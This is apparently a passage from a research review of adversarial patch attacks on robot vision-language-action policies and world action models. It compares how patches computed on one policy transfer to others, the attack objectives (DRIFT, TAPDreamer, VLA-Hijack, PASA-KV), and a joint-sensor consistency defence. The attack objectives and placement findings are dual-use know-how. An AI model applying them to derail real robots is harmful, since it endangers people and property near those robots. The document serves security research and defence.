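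Lu and colleagues tested which parts of the attack mattered by removing them, using the general model as the surrogate and the separate models as victims. Removing any one of the imitation of a robust surrogate, the attention objective or the command-word objective raised success from 61.5% to between 62.25% and 63.5%, which is within the uncertainty of 400 runs. Removing the objective that controls the direction of the feature change raised it to 70.75%, and removing both feature objectives raised it to 85.75%.

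There is another reason to put little trust in the small differences. When the researchers limited the command-word objective to action words, the robot's success rate rose to 71.25%, and with only direction words it rose to 75%. Shortening the word list weakened the attack more than dropping the objective altogether. The most likely explanation is that patches vary considerably from one optimisation to the next, and each figure comes from a single patch.

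Patch size had a much larger effect. As the patch grew from 3% of the image to 10%, average success fell from 79.75% to 20.75%. Lu and colleagues didn't test random patches of each size, so some of the drop may be because larger patches hide more of the scene.

The attack had far less effect on π0. Lu and colleagues report in their supplement that a patch computed on the general model lowered π0's success rate from 92% to 83.5%, a slightly larger drop than the patch from the Long version caused. The most harmful of the older action attacks on the general model left π0 at 89%, so the new patch lowered success by 5.5 points more, which is weak evidence of transfer. π0 and OpenVLA both use the SigLIP encoder, but this evidently did not help the attacker much.

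### From a world action model to other policies

*One Patch, Many Policies* shows that π0 is not generally resistant. Liu and colleagues computed patches on FastWAM, a world action model, and tried them on two other world action models and two VLAs. One version of the patch maximises the size of the change in the action expert's final values, and the other maximises the change in their direction.

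Lu and colleagues kept their patch clear of the objects, but Liu and colleagues laid theirs, a 25-centimetre square, on the tabletop beneath the object the robot had to move. The simulator drew it in perspective in both camera views, with the object and the robot's arm covering part of it. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO for whichever version of the patch worked better on each policy. The last column gives the rates with the same patch at three other places on the tabletop.

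| Policy | No patch | Random, under object | Optimised, under object | Optimised, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50% | 73.25–85.75% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 81.25–91.00% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75% | 74.75–90.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 49.25% | 75.25–86.25% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 24.25% | 50.00–77.00% |

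On the four victims, the optimised patch cut success rates by 38 to 56 points more than a patch of random noise in the same place. This is the strongest evidence so far of transfer between robot policies that are not closely related. Of the successes that remained under the random patch, the attack removed 68% for π0 and 60% for LaWAM, but only 48% for FastWAM, the policy it was optimised on. A patch that exploited quirks of FastWAM should have harmed FastWAM most, so this one must exploit something the policies share.

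Both the patch's pattern and its position were necessary for the large drop in success. LaWAM succeeded 92.25% of the time with a random-noise patch under the object and at least 81.25% with the optimised patch elsewhere, but only 36.75% with the optimised patch under the object. Liu and colleagues didn't test random-noise patches at the other positions, so the effect of the optimised pattern there is unknown. Position plausibly matters because a patch under the object fills much of the wrist camera's view just as the gripper closes, when a small error is enough to miss the object.

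A further test by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. In six tasks that involve moving two objects, they put the patch beneath the second object. Across all five policies, the robots completed only 7 of 300 runs with the patch that changes direction. In 265 of the 293 failures, they had already handled the first object correctly. The patch was on the table from the beginning, but the robots usually failed only when they reached the object above it. An attacker can therefore choose which object a robot will mishandle by moving the patch, without computing a new one. This kind of targeting doesn't require control over individual movements, which may be why it transfers when targeted attacks usually don't.

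The effect also depended on the task. Averaged over the four victims, the same patch did 76 points more harm than noise in the Object suite and 55 in Long, but only 34 in Goal and 26 in Spatial. Liu and colleagues had optimised the patch on Long, where some tasks, like those in Object, involve putting groceries in a basket. A patch therefore seems to transfer better to scenes that resemble those used to make it, even when the policy changes.

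### Shared parts or shared demonstrations?

Whether these results support the component account depends on what the victims share with FastWAM, which is fairly clear for the two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. FastWAM learned by predicting video, and it reads images with a public variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. The two VLAs use other encoders and build on language models. But all three policies learned from LIBERO demonstrations, and the researchers tested them in LIBERO scenes.

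Liu and colleagues don't trace where the pretrained parts of LaWAM and Cosmos Policy came from, so either model could share a component with FastWAM. Shared components may have helped the patch transfer in some cases, but strong transfer didn't require them. If they were the main cause, the patch should have harmed the other world action models much more than the VLAs. Relative to the random patch, it removed 60% of LaWAM's successes and 55% of Cosmos Policy's, compared with 44% for OpenVLA-OFT and 68% for π0.

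This result favours the feature account, the only one that clearly predicts strong transfer between policies with different ancestors and the same robot data. It doesn't rule out the representation account, because capable policies might respond similarly to a vivid pattern beneath an object even if they learned from different demonstrations. Researchers could decide between the two accounts by training the victim policy on LIBERO tasks with different objects and textures, then testing it on scenes that both policies can handle.

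The contrast with the earlier π0 experiment still needs explaining, because the OpenVLA surrogate had also learned from LIBERO demonstrations in one of the two set-ups. Much of the difference probably comes from where the patch was placed. When Liu and colleagues recomputed the attack of Lu and colleagues on FastWAM and put the patch beneath the object, π0 succeeded 49% of the time, 27 points below its rate with a random patch. With Liu and colleagues' own patch in its least effective position, π0 still succeeded 77% of the time. The small drop in the earlier experiment therefore reflects the patch's position as much as π0 itself. The surrogate also differed, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

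### When world action models do share an encoder

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*, tested the component account much more directly. They computed a patch on the public VAE alone, using six images from one task, and tried it on policies that contain this encoder. The attack maximises

average of | E(image with patch) − E(image) |,

where E is the encoder's output and the average covers every position and channel. It uses no actions, rewards or predicted future images. The table gives success rates on LIBERO and on RoboTwin, a benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. Each benchmark had its own patch, and the random patch had the same size and position.

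| Victim | Benchmark | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | LIBERO | 97.65% | 81.45% | 0.00% |
| DreamWAM, without future images | LIBERO | 97.50% | 84.55% | 1.45% |
| DreamWAM, with future images | LIBERO | 97.70% | 86.10% | 1.00% |
| FastWAM | RoboTwin | 90.86% | 79.20% | 0.00% |
| Motus | RoboTwin | 86.62% | 82.40% | 10.60% |

Sharing the encoder was enough for near-total transfer, even though the policies generate actions in different ways and one version of DreamWAM doesn't use predicted future images to choose them. Patches computed on Prismatic-7B worked far less well on OpenVLA, whose developers had trained the encoder further. These results suggest that policies reliably inherit a component's weaknesses when developers reuse it unchanged, but only partly when they fine-tune it.

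The patch covers about 6.5% of the image, but it disturbs the encoder's output almost everywhere. Just before an attention layer in the middle of the encoder, less than 1% of the squared change lies outside the area under the patch. Just after that layer, the share is 71%, and in the final output it is 79%. With a random patch, this share never exceeds 1.3%. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues restored the layer's attention weights to their clean values, about a third of the change remained in both the encoder's output and the policy's actions.

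The patch also disturbs the encoder's output in nearly the same way in every scene. Between tasks, the changes in the output had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for the random patch, although the clean outputs had a similarity of only 0.37. This consistency is why six images are enough to make a universal patch. Every policy that uses the encoder receives the same disturbance.

### Why TAPDreamer did poorly in the retest

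TAPDreamer was much less effective in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. When they recomputed the attack on FastWAM under their own conditions, FastWAM still succeeded 41.5% of the time, whereas the original experiment had reduced its success to zero. The attack barely affected the other policies. LaWAM succeeded 88.5% of the time, less than 4 points below its rate with a random patch, and the corresponding gaps for Cosmos Policy, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 were 4 points or less.

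The main difference is that the original TAPDreamer patch was inserted into the camera image rather than placed in the scene. Lu, Jiang and colleagues replaced an 81-by-81-pixel square in the upper left corner of the main camera's image, so the policy always saw exactly the same pixels in the same place. In practice, an attacker would need to control the camera feed or use something like a sticker fixed to the lens. In the retest, the patch lay on the table, partly hidden by objects. Its size, angle and position in each image varied from task to task, and in the wrist camera's image they also changed as the arm moved.

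Lu, Jiang and colleagues had already found that each patch worked only in the corner it was optimised for. When they moved their finished patch to another corner, FastWAM succeeded between 93.5% and 95% of the time, about as often as with random noise there. A new patch optimised for any of those corners reduced success to zero again, so the encoder can be attacked from any corner. Liu and colleagues did optimise their TAPDreamer patch for its place under the object, but that one pattern had to work across many positions and angles, which is a much harder problem.

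The choice of victims probably also matters. DreamWAM and Motus reuse FastWAM's encoder, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have different ones. The retested patch did 21 points more harm than noise on FastWAM but at most about 4 points more on any other policy, as we would expect if it exploited a weakness specific to FastWAM's encoder. If so, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy may not share that weakness either. The attack designed by Liu and colleagues acts on values near the end of the policy, and it transferred to all four, so those policies may be more alike in how they act on a scene than in how they first encode it.

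Transfer in the other direction, from VLAs to FastWAM, has been weak. Lu, Jiang and colleagues computed patches on VLAs with UADA and with the attack from *When Robots Obey the Patch*, made them the same size as their own patches, and tested them on FastWAM. FastWAM still completed its tasks in 75.85% and 76.55% of runs respectively, only 5 to 6 points below its success rate with a random patch. With 2,000 runs per condition, this gap is unlikely to be chance. The team did not test these patches beneath the task object, where transfer to the VLAs was strongest, so placement, rather than a difference between the policies, may explain the asymmetry.

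### Textures and altered instructions

An attacker can also put the adversarial pattern on the surface of an object. *UniTexture* (Dai and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with textures that work across tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, such textures look consistent from different viewpoints but depend on the shape of the object, and they can steer a policy towards actions the attacker chooses. A single policy uses the same encoder for every task, so a texture's success across tasks is little evidence that a second policy has the same weakness.

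Altered instructions may transfer too. *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Jones and colleagues (2025), who adapted a method for attacking language models to VLAs. The method uses the gradient to replace words or fragments of the instruction, and instructions optimised on one model can work on others. The component account would predict the strongest transfer between policies with the same language model, such as OpenVLA and UniVLA. But an altered instruction may have little effect on a policy that hardly depends on the text, as Shi and colleagues found for π0.5 on LIBERO.

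## Whether iterative action generation blocks a transferred attack

π0 and π0.5 both generate actions by flow matching, and both have largely withstood patches computed on OpenVLA. Pang and colleagues attribute π0.5's resistance partly to the repeated refinement of its actions. If refinement does smooth out disturbances from the image, a flow-matching policy could inherit all the weaknesses of its ancestor model and still be safe from patches computed on that model.

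### Evidence for smoothing

The main evidence that flow-matching policies are unusually robust comes from *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested three policies on LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance, including image noise, changed lighting, reworded instructions and errors added to the motor commands. π0's average success was 27.9 points higher than OpenVLA's and 5.1 points higher than π0-FAST's. π0-FAST has the same vision-language backbone as π0 but generates its actions as tokens, so the 5.1-point gap is the better estimate of what the action head contributes. Guo and colleagues attribute this gap to the action head but don't claim that the head smooths errors away.

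Smoothing can't explain much of π0's lead over OpenVLA. Five of the disturbances changed the action after the policy had generated it, so no refinement steps remained to smooth out the change. Under these five, π0 still succeeded in 44.5% of runs on average and OpenVLA in 17.7%, a gap almost as large as the overall one. π0 leads partly because it is better at the tasks. It succeeded in 96.0% of undisturbed runs, while OpenVLA succeeded in 69% to 77% of runs without a patch in the attack experiments described earlier.

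Nor did Guo and colleagues optimise any of the image disturbances against the policies, so their results are weak evidence about adversarial patches.

### What refinement does to an error

In π0, each of the K = 10 refinement steps adds the learned velocity v divided by K:

a_(k+1) = a_k + v(a_k, τ, o) / K, with τ = k/K,

where a₀ is the initial noise and o the observation. In a perfectly trained policy, the velocity is

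v = (â − a) / (1 − τ),

where â is the average of all the actions that could still result, given the observation and the current draft a. The draft moves towards the action the policy currently expects, fast enough to arrive by the last step.

Suppose only one action is correct, so that â stays the same whatever the draft. An error of 0.9 in the draft after the first step is then 0.8 after the second, 0.7 after the third and zero after the tenth. This is the smoothing that Pang and colleagues have in mind, but it removes only errors in the draft. A patch stays in the image during all ten steps, so it can change â. If it does, the same steps move the draft to the wrong action.

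Errors in the draft can also grow if more than one action is correct. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left (−1) or on the right (+1), both equally common in its training data, and the starting noise follows a standard normal distribution. Two drafts start at −0.1 and 0.1. At first, a draft's position is a poor indication of its route, so the policy moves both drafts towards 0, the average of the two routes, and the gap narrows from 0.2 to 0.14 in four steps. After that, position becomes a better indication, and the policy moves each draft towards the nearer route. The drafts end at −1 and 1, ten times as far apart as they began.

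### A patch aimed at the first step

Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, tested the smoothing claim directly. They had full access to π0 and π0.5, and optimised a patch to change the velocity as much as possible at the first refinement step alone:

objective = average of ‖ v(a₀, 0, o with patch) − v(a₀, 0, o) ‖².

They pasted the patch over the gripper in the wrist camera's image. The patch measured 32 by 32 pixels (about 2% of the image) for π0 and 64 by 64 pixels (about 8%) for π0.5. They optimised it on images from the Spatial suite and tested it on all four suites.

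The table shows the share of the original successes that each patch removed and the approximate success rate that remained. All the optimised patches are white-box. UADA attacks the actions, and EDPA attacks the encoder's output. The patch sizes are those given above, except that EDPA also used the larger patch on π0.

| Patch | π0: removed | π0: success left | π0.5: removed | π0.5: success left |
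|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.0% | – | 97.3% |
| Random | 3.7% | 92% | 6.5% | 91% |
| UADA | 13.2% | 83% | 30.5% | 68% |
| EDPA | 25.3% | 71% | 1.5% | 96% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 0.2% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Flow matching doesn't protect a policy from an attacker who has its parameters. Both policies had looked robust because the older attacks weren't good at finding the weakness. Even UADA sometimes found it. Its results on π0.5 varied so much between three optimisation runs that one patch probably made the policy fail almost every time, while the other two had almost no effect.

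In the five rollouts that Tae and Lee examined closely, the patch made π0 close its gripper within the first seven control steps, long before it was near an object, rather than at around step 46. In one task, 28% to 33% of the attention from the word "bowl" to the wrist image went to the patch, compared with 1.7% for the same area without a patch. The attack therefore disturbs how the policy processes the scene as well as how it refines its actions.

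π0 had some tolerance for weak disturbances. When Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel could move from its starting colour, the patch removed at most 8.2% of π0's successes at a limit of 0.05 and 97% at a limit of 0.1.

### Why an early error matters

To follow one error through the process, Tae and Lee gave π0 the patched image during a single refinement step and the clean image during the others. When the patch appeared in an early step, the difference from the normal velocity first shrank and then grew about threefold, even though the patch was gone. The two-route example has the same pattern, but Tae and Lee don't show that competing actions cause it in π0.

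The first step matters because every later step builds on its result, so an error there can grow over the nine steps that follow. The policy also depends most on the image at the first step, because the draft is still pure noise and contains no information about the right action. Near the end, the draft already contains most of the movement, so the image affects the result less.

The experiments better support the claim that early steps matter in general than the claim that the first step has a special role. Patches optimised for any one of the first six steps removed nearly all of π0's successes, while patches optimised for any one of the last four removed almost none. Tae and Lee chose the first step partly because attacking it takes the least computation, since the optimiser doesn't have to run any earlier steps.

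Optimising the patch for the first three or five steps removed 77.5% and 79.7% of successes respectively, but optimising it for all ten removed only 14.9%. Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. The pixel changes that most disturb the first step partly oppose those that most disturb the last, with a cosine of about −0.35. The sum of the gradients for all ten steps was only 45% as long as it would have been if they had all pointed in the same direction. Removing the conflicting parts of the gradients raised the ten-step attack's effect to 30.9%.

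Conflict between the gradients probably explains at most part of the 22-point drop. With three steps, only about 6% of their combined length cancelled, which seems too little to cause a drop that large. The optimiser also used only the sign of each gradient entry, so a shorter gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless its direction changes too.

### A shared weakness without a shared attack

Tae and Lee then tested the patch made for each policy on the other policy. Both policies are built on PaliGemma and trained on LIBERO demonstrations, so transfer between them should be relatively likely.

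| Surrogate and victim | Patch size | Successes removed | Success left | Removed by a random patch of this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 to π0.5 | 32 pixels | 0.4% | 97% | Not tested |
| π0 to π0.5 | 64 pixels | 8.9% | 89% | 6.5% |
| π0.5 to π0 | 64 pixels | 24.7% | 72% | Not tested |

The large patch from π0 harmed π0.5 barely more than noise did, and the difference could be chance. Transfer from π0.5 to π0 is probably real, because a small random patch removed only 3.7% of π0's successes, and a larger random patch would have to do almost seven times as much damage to explain the whole effect.

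Two policies share a kind of weakness if each has some gripper patch that can derail its early refinement steps, but they share an attack only if the same patch derails both. DRIFT shows that π0 and π0.5 share the weakness but provides little evidence that they share an attack. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues built linear and quadratic digit classifiers that were both fragile, but the change that fooled either one did not fool the other.

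An attacker needs only one printed patch if the same attack works on several policies. If the policies share only a weakness, the attacker needs the parameters of each one or a better surrogate.

Poor transfer doesn't prove that a shared attack is impossible. Tae and Lee didn't optimise a patch on both policies at once, so the optimisation didn't favour patterns that would also affect the second policy. Optimising on more than one model at once had helped targeted attacks transfer between image classifiers. Their patches also seem to depend on fine detail, because compressing the camera images to a JPEG quality of about 50 blocked most of the attack in three of the four suites. Two related policies may differ most in how they respond to such detail.

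Attacks can transfer between other related policies with almost no loss of effect. *BadWAM* (2026) reports that an attack computed directly on one world action model lowered that model's success rate from 98.1% to 61.5%, while an attack computed on a related model lowered it to 64.1%. Even the direct attack was far weaker than DRIFT, so it may have relied less on features specific to one model.

### Earlier evidence from diffusion policies

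Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, which also turns noise into an action over many steps. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (2024) presented the first white-box attacks on diffusion policies that use camera images. The attacks degraded the policies' performance on six manipulation tasks, and the paper attributes this vulnerability to the image encoder. This was evidence, two years before DRIFT, that repeated refinement doesn't stop a well-designed attack.

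Diffusion policies did look more robust to transferred attacks. *How vulnerable is my policy?* (Patil, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared five algorithms for behaviour cloning, which means training a robot to imitate demonstrations. Each policy had its own separately trained ResNet-18 image encoder. The researchers computed a universal perturbation on each policy and tried it on the other four.

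The table gives results for Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Scores run from 0 to 1. Implicit behaviour cloning also chooses actions iteratively, by rating candidates and searching for the best one.

| Victim | Random noise | Attacks from the other four | Its own attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 0.60 | 0.14 to 0.27 | 0.10 |
| LSTM-GMM (a network with memory) | 0.61 | 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.09 |
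| VQ-BET (picks from learned movements) | 0.55 | 0.17 to 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 0.64 | 0.24 to 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.82 | 0.61 to 0.80 | 0.14 |

Transferred attacks lowered the diffusion policy's success much less than any other policy's, but an attack made against the diffusion policy itself lowered it drastically. On Lift, an easier task, attacks made against the other policies did not lower its success at all. These results are better evidence for the smoothing claim than any result from π0.5, because the researchers varied the algorithm while keeping the task and the encoder design the same.

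It still doesn't show that refinement causes the resistance. Implicit behaviour cloning is also iterative, and transferred attacks harmed it considerably. Patil and colleagues also found that the diffusion policy became more robust when it carried out more actions per camera image. They suggest that the policy then receives perturbed images less often, so errors have fewer chances to build up. The same could be true of π0.5, which carried out five actions per image in Tae and Lee's experiments.

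Attacks on the diffusion policy also transferred well to the other algorithms. For example, they lowered plain behaviour cloning to 0.27, compared with 0.60 under random noise. This fits the earlier finding that sturdier surrogates often produce more transferable attacks, as does the result that π0.5's patch harmed π0 more than π0's patch harmed π0.5.

Patil and colleagues then kept the algorithm the same and changed the image encoder from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50. On Push-T, the transferred attacks lowered the diffusion policy's score by 31% and the other policies' scores by 53% to 68%. On Lift, losses ranged from none for the diffusion policy to 75% for LSTM-GMM. These tests had no random-noise control, but the large losses on Push-T suggest that changing the encoder doesn't remove most of the shared weakness.

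Patil and colleagues report that attacks on the diffusion policy work best at the later refinement steps, whereas DRIFT reports that late-step patches barely affected π0. Unlike DRIFT, Patil and colleagues recomputed this attack for every new image. Their diffusion policy also adds fresh noise at each step, which could remove the effect of an early error. The most vulnerable step may therefore depend on the policy and the attack.

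They also tried deliberate smoothing as a defence, averaging the policy's actions over several noisy copies of the image. Against an attack recomputed for each image, this raised the diffusion policy's success on Lift from 25% to 98%, but its score on Push-T only from 0.23 to 0.24. Patil and colleagues point out that Push-T often allows several good movements, and averaging them can produce a bad one.

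### Why transferred patches fail on π0.5

Smoothing is the least convincing of the three explanations for π0.5's resistance. It can't explain why π0.5 is harder to attack than π0, since both use ten refinement steps. Other transferred attacks have also succeeded despite repeated refinement. The patch computed on FastWAM severely degraded π0's performance, and a patch that Lu and colleagues computed on a public video encoder reduced FastWAM's success rate to zero.

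*PASA-KV* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the attack's objective matters much more than the number of steps a model takes to generate its actions. The team optimised patches with full access to three world action models and tested them on LIBERO's Long suite, with 500 runs per result. FastWAM and LingBot-VA refined their actions in ten steps, and Cosmos Policy generated them in one. The table gives success rates. The study reports no random-patch control for these attacks.

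| Attack | FastWAM | LingBot-VA | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| From *When Robots Obey the Patch* | 90.8% | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| From *Diffusion Policy Attacker* | 81.0% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| UADA | 71.4% | 95.0% | 89.2% |
| DRIFT | 53.0% | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| PASA-KV | 0.0% | 87.2% | 89.2% |

FastWAM was almost unaffected by one attack and failed completely under another. Cosmos Policy kept most of its successes, though it should have been the easiest model to attack if more refinement meant more protection. The models differ in many other ways, and LingBot-VA's patch was smaller, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from refinement.

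The PASA-KV attack targets the visual information that the action generator actually reads. The generator adds up the information from all parts of the image in proportion to their attention shares. If a patch changes the information at position j by δ_j, and that position has an attention share of w_j, the total changes by

Σ w_j δ_j, summed over all positions j.

A change of 10 at a position with a share of 0.001 adds only 0.01, while a change of 1 at a position with a share of 0.3 adds 0.3. A patch can also change the shares themselves. Wu and colleagues compared two ways of using a short trial attack to choose which three layers of FastWAM to attack. FastWAM's success rate fell to 47.5% when they chose the layers where the trial had moved the representation most, and to 1.5% when they chose the layers where the trial had most increased what the action generator read.

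This may be why the patches made on PaliGemma, π0.5's ancestor, failed. PaliGemma has no action generator, so Pang and colleagues could disrupt its representation but couldn't tell which parts π0.5 would use. The DRIFT experiments support this explanation. An encoder attack on π0.5's vision-language part did no more harm than noise, while an attack of the same size on its velocity eliminated nearly all successes. If an encoder attack fails even with full access to the policy, that is enough to explain why it fails when made on the ancestor. However, Tae and Lee patched only the wrist camera, and a patch in the main view might have done more.

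DRIFT's own patches transferred weakly from π0 to π0.5, plausibly because the two policies' representations differ. A poor objective doesn't explain the result, since the same objective worked on both policies when the attacker had full access. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that π0.5's developers trained it on several kinds of data together to help it cope with new environments. This training could have changed which patterns disturb it, though the patches may also have exploited quirks that differ between any two separately trained policies.

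Researchers could test smoothing by applying the same PaliGemma patches to π0 and π0-FAST, which share a backbone but generate actions differently. If refinement protects π0, the patches should harm π0-FAST much more. They could also vary the number of refinement steps in one policy while keeping the patch and the number of actions per image fixed. If neither change affects how much harm the patches do, the explanation must be the representation or the attack.

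## Whether attacks survive a change of robot body

The word "cross-embodiment" can refer to at least four changes. A policy may control another arm or gripper, which changes what the robot looks like. It may receive images from cameras in other positions, which changes the patch's size and angle. It may produce actions in another format, which can defeat an attack optimised through the old action head. It may also move from a simulator to a real robot, which adds printing errors, changing light and mechanical play.

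### One simulated arm

All the LIBERO experiments use the same robot. According to *FRAM* (2026), the benchmark simulates a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, with one external camera and one on the wrist. Liu and colleagues, who developed LIBERO, also assumed the same action space for every task. A patch that transfers from FastWAM to π0 in LIBERO therefore works on a second model controlling the same robot.

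Nor did Lu, Jiang and colleagues carry a patch from LIBERO's single arm to RoboTwin's two-armed robots.

*BridgeData V2* (2023) contains real photographs of a WidowX 250, a small robot arm. A patch computed on these photographs and tested in LIBERO has to work against a policy that controls a different arm, in a simulator, with different cameras. Pang and colleagues ran this test with patches computed on Prismatic-7B. The patches worked about as well when computed with WidowX photographs as with LIBERO images.

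### A patch that imitates an arm

Xu and colleagues noticed that patches optimised only to cause wrong actions often end up looking like robot joints. Fu and colleagues propose in *VLA-Hijack* that this happens because a policy must find its own arm in the image before it can work out how to move the hand to an object. If a patch produces the features of an arm, the policy plans its movements from the wrong starting point.

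The attack has two objectives. The first is to make the encoder's output for the patched image as different as possible from its output for the clean image, with up to three times as much weight on the squares that receive the most attention. The second is to make the patch's own features resemble an arm, by alternately matching them to words such as "claw" and to the average features of the arm in clean images.

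A patch computed on the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for the Spatial suite was tested on 11 other policies, with 500 runs each. The table gives average success rates.

| Patch | OpenVLA (3 versions) | UniVLA (4) | CronusVLA (4) | All 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 93.2% | 90.5% | 84.9% |
| Plain picture of an arm | 55.3% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
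| UADA, on hand position | 3.8% | 81.7% | 87.3% | 62.5% |
| VLA-Hijack | 0.1% | 26.5% | 79.0% | 38.4% |

The overall average of 38.4% combines three very different results. The other OpenVLA versions failed almost every time under the new attack, but the older UADA attack was nearly as effective on them. The new attack made the most difference on UniVLA, whose success rate was 67 points lower than with random noise. CronusVLA's success rate fell by less than 12 points.

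UniVLA's results also varied greatly between suites. Its Object version failed every run, while its Goal version still succeeded 74.8% of the time. But the Goal version can be attacked, because a patch computed on UniVLA's own Object version lowered its success rate to 22.0%.

These three families produce actions in different formats, so the experiment is a good test of whether the attack survives a change of format. The attack doesn't use OpenVLA's action head, and it kept much of its strength when transferred from OpenVLA, which outputs tokens, to UniVLA, which outputs movement codes.

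### Does the patch need to look like the victim's arm?

Fu and colleagues also computed a patch on the general OpenVLA model using BridgeData V2 photographs. With this patch, average task success across 12 LIBERO policies was 36.3%, compared with 83.9% for random noise and 76.6% for the plain picture of an arm. The patch computed on simulated images gave an average of 35.2% for the same policies, so the patch computed on photographs of a WidowX was almost as effective.

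They conclude that the attack exploits a general concept of a robot arm, which stays the same across real and simulated scenes. But Pang and colleagues' patches transferred in the same way without imitating an arm. We would expect the attack to transfer even if the patch mainly disrupts the encoder in a general way. OpenVLA had also learned from demonstrations by many kinds of robot before being fine-tuned for LIBERO, so neither arm was necessarily new to it.

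The real-photograph patch worked even though neither the surrogate nor the images used to compute it came from LIBERO. UniVLA's average success rate was 26.5% with this patch too, so the surrogate doesn't need to have learned from the LIBERO demonstrations. This counts against the strict feature account, but a broader version, in which policies learn similar features from different robot datasets, could still explain the result.

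The comparison with older attacks in this experiment is less reliable. Fu and colleagues report that the OpenVLA versions had an average success rate of 64.2% under UADA patches computed on real photographs, close to the 68.2% under random noise. In the earlier tests by Wang, Lu and their colleagues, such patches had reduced the success rate to zero. Much of the new attack's lead of more than 40 percentage points may therefore come from a weak reproduction of the older attacks.

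### Shared ancestry or a shared need to find the arm?

Common ancestry explains part of the pattern. OpenVLA and UniVLA both descend from Prismatic-7B, and attacks transfer between them in both directions. Patches computed on the four UniVLA versions left OpenVLA with average task success rates of 4% to 22%, but left CronusVLA at 81% to 86%.

CronusVLA doesn't fit this explanation well, because it may be closely related to OpenVLA. Li, Yang and colleagues built its 7-billion-parameter version from SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2, pretrained it with OpenVLA's recipe on 27 datasets, and then adapted it to use several images (*Transferring Latent Motion Across Time for Multi-Frame Prediction in Manipulation*, 2025). If Fu and colleagues attacked this version, their target shares more of its training history with OpenVLA than UniVLA does, yet it was much harder to attack than UniVLA.

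A smaller version uses the same kinds of encoder with a different language model, Qwen2.5. Fu and colleagues don't say which version they used. Their model had a success rate of 86.2% on Long without a patch, while Li and colleagues reported 68.7% for the large version and 59.5% for the small one. Fu and colleagues may have attacked a later model with different inputs.

The arm hypothesis doesn't easily explain CronusVLA's resistance either, since that policy controls the same simulated arm and should also need to find it in the image. CronusVLA may resist the patch because it combines the current image with several earlier ones. Li and colleagues found that it performed better than OpenVLA when something frequently blocked the camera, and they suggest that it can give less weight to corrupted images. A patch corrupts every image, but the policy might still distinguish a fixed patch from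 the real arm because only the arm moves between images. Nobody has tested whether combining images protects against the patch. Fu and colleagues also didn't compute a patch on CronusVLA itself, so we don't know whether it is hard to attack or merely lacks the weakness this patch exploits.

The plain picture of an arm tests the hypothesis more directly. Across the four OpenVLA versions, the average success rate was 68.2% with random noise and 50.0% with the picture. For the Spatial version, it fell from 73.2% to 33.8%. But UniVLA lost only 3.5 points and CronusVLA less than one. The optimised patch must therefore affect UniVLA in a way that an ordinary picture of an arm does not.

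*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* provides better evidence for the hypothesis. It tested the effect of adding a second, natural-looking robot arm to the image. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 68.0% to 4.0%, and π0's fell from 92.0% to 45.3%. Nobody had optimised the image of the added arm, and π0 doesn't descend from Prismatic-7B, so weaknesses inherited from that model can't explain π0's drop. However, the closed-loop results don't include a different object of the same size, so they don't show how much of the drop came from clutter.

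Experiments that removed parts of the *VLA-Hijack* attack suggest that it depends partly on imitating an arm, but more on an objective that isn't specific to arms. This objective disrupts the clean image's features, with extra weight on whatever receives attention, including the target object, and some weight on every other part of the image. Without it, the attack became nearly harmless. Removing either way of imitating an arm also weakened the attack, but less. UniVLA's average success stayed between 26% and 36% as the weight on imitation varied from 0.1 to 0.5.

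A decisive control experiment would keep the disruption but make the patch imitate something else, such as a mug. If only the arm version transferred well, its resemblance to an arm would be the reason. Until someone runs this experiment, the most plausible explanation is that sensitivity to arm-like features contributes to the attack on some policies, while broader disruption of a related encoder accounts for much of the transfer to UniVLA.

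### Checking the image against the joint sensors

A patch can change where the arm appears to be in a policy's visual features, but not the readings from the robot's joints. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* describes a defence that compares the two.

1. The system calculates the arm's position from its joint angles and known shape.
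2. It uses the camera's calibrated position to mark the squares of the image where the arm should appear.
3. It scores how closely each square's features resemble those of the robot rather than the background, based on ordinary images collected in advance.
4. It turns the scores into weights π_k that add up to 1, and measures how far the robot-like squares lie from the expected region.

The measure of disagreement is

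D = √( Σ π_k · d_k² ), summed over all squares k,

where d_k is the distance from square k to the nearest square where the arm should be. If all the weight lies in the expected region, D is 0. If a patch eight squares away receives 10% of the weight, D is √(0.1 × 64), or about 2.5. When D exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the squares that contribute most to the disagreement and stops the encoder from using them.

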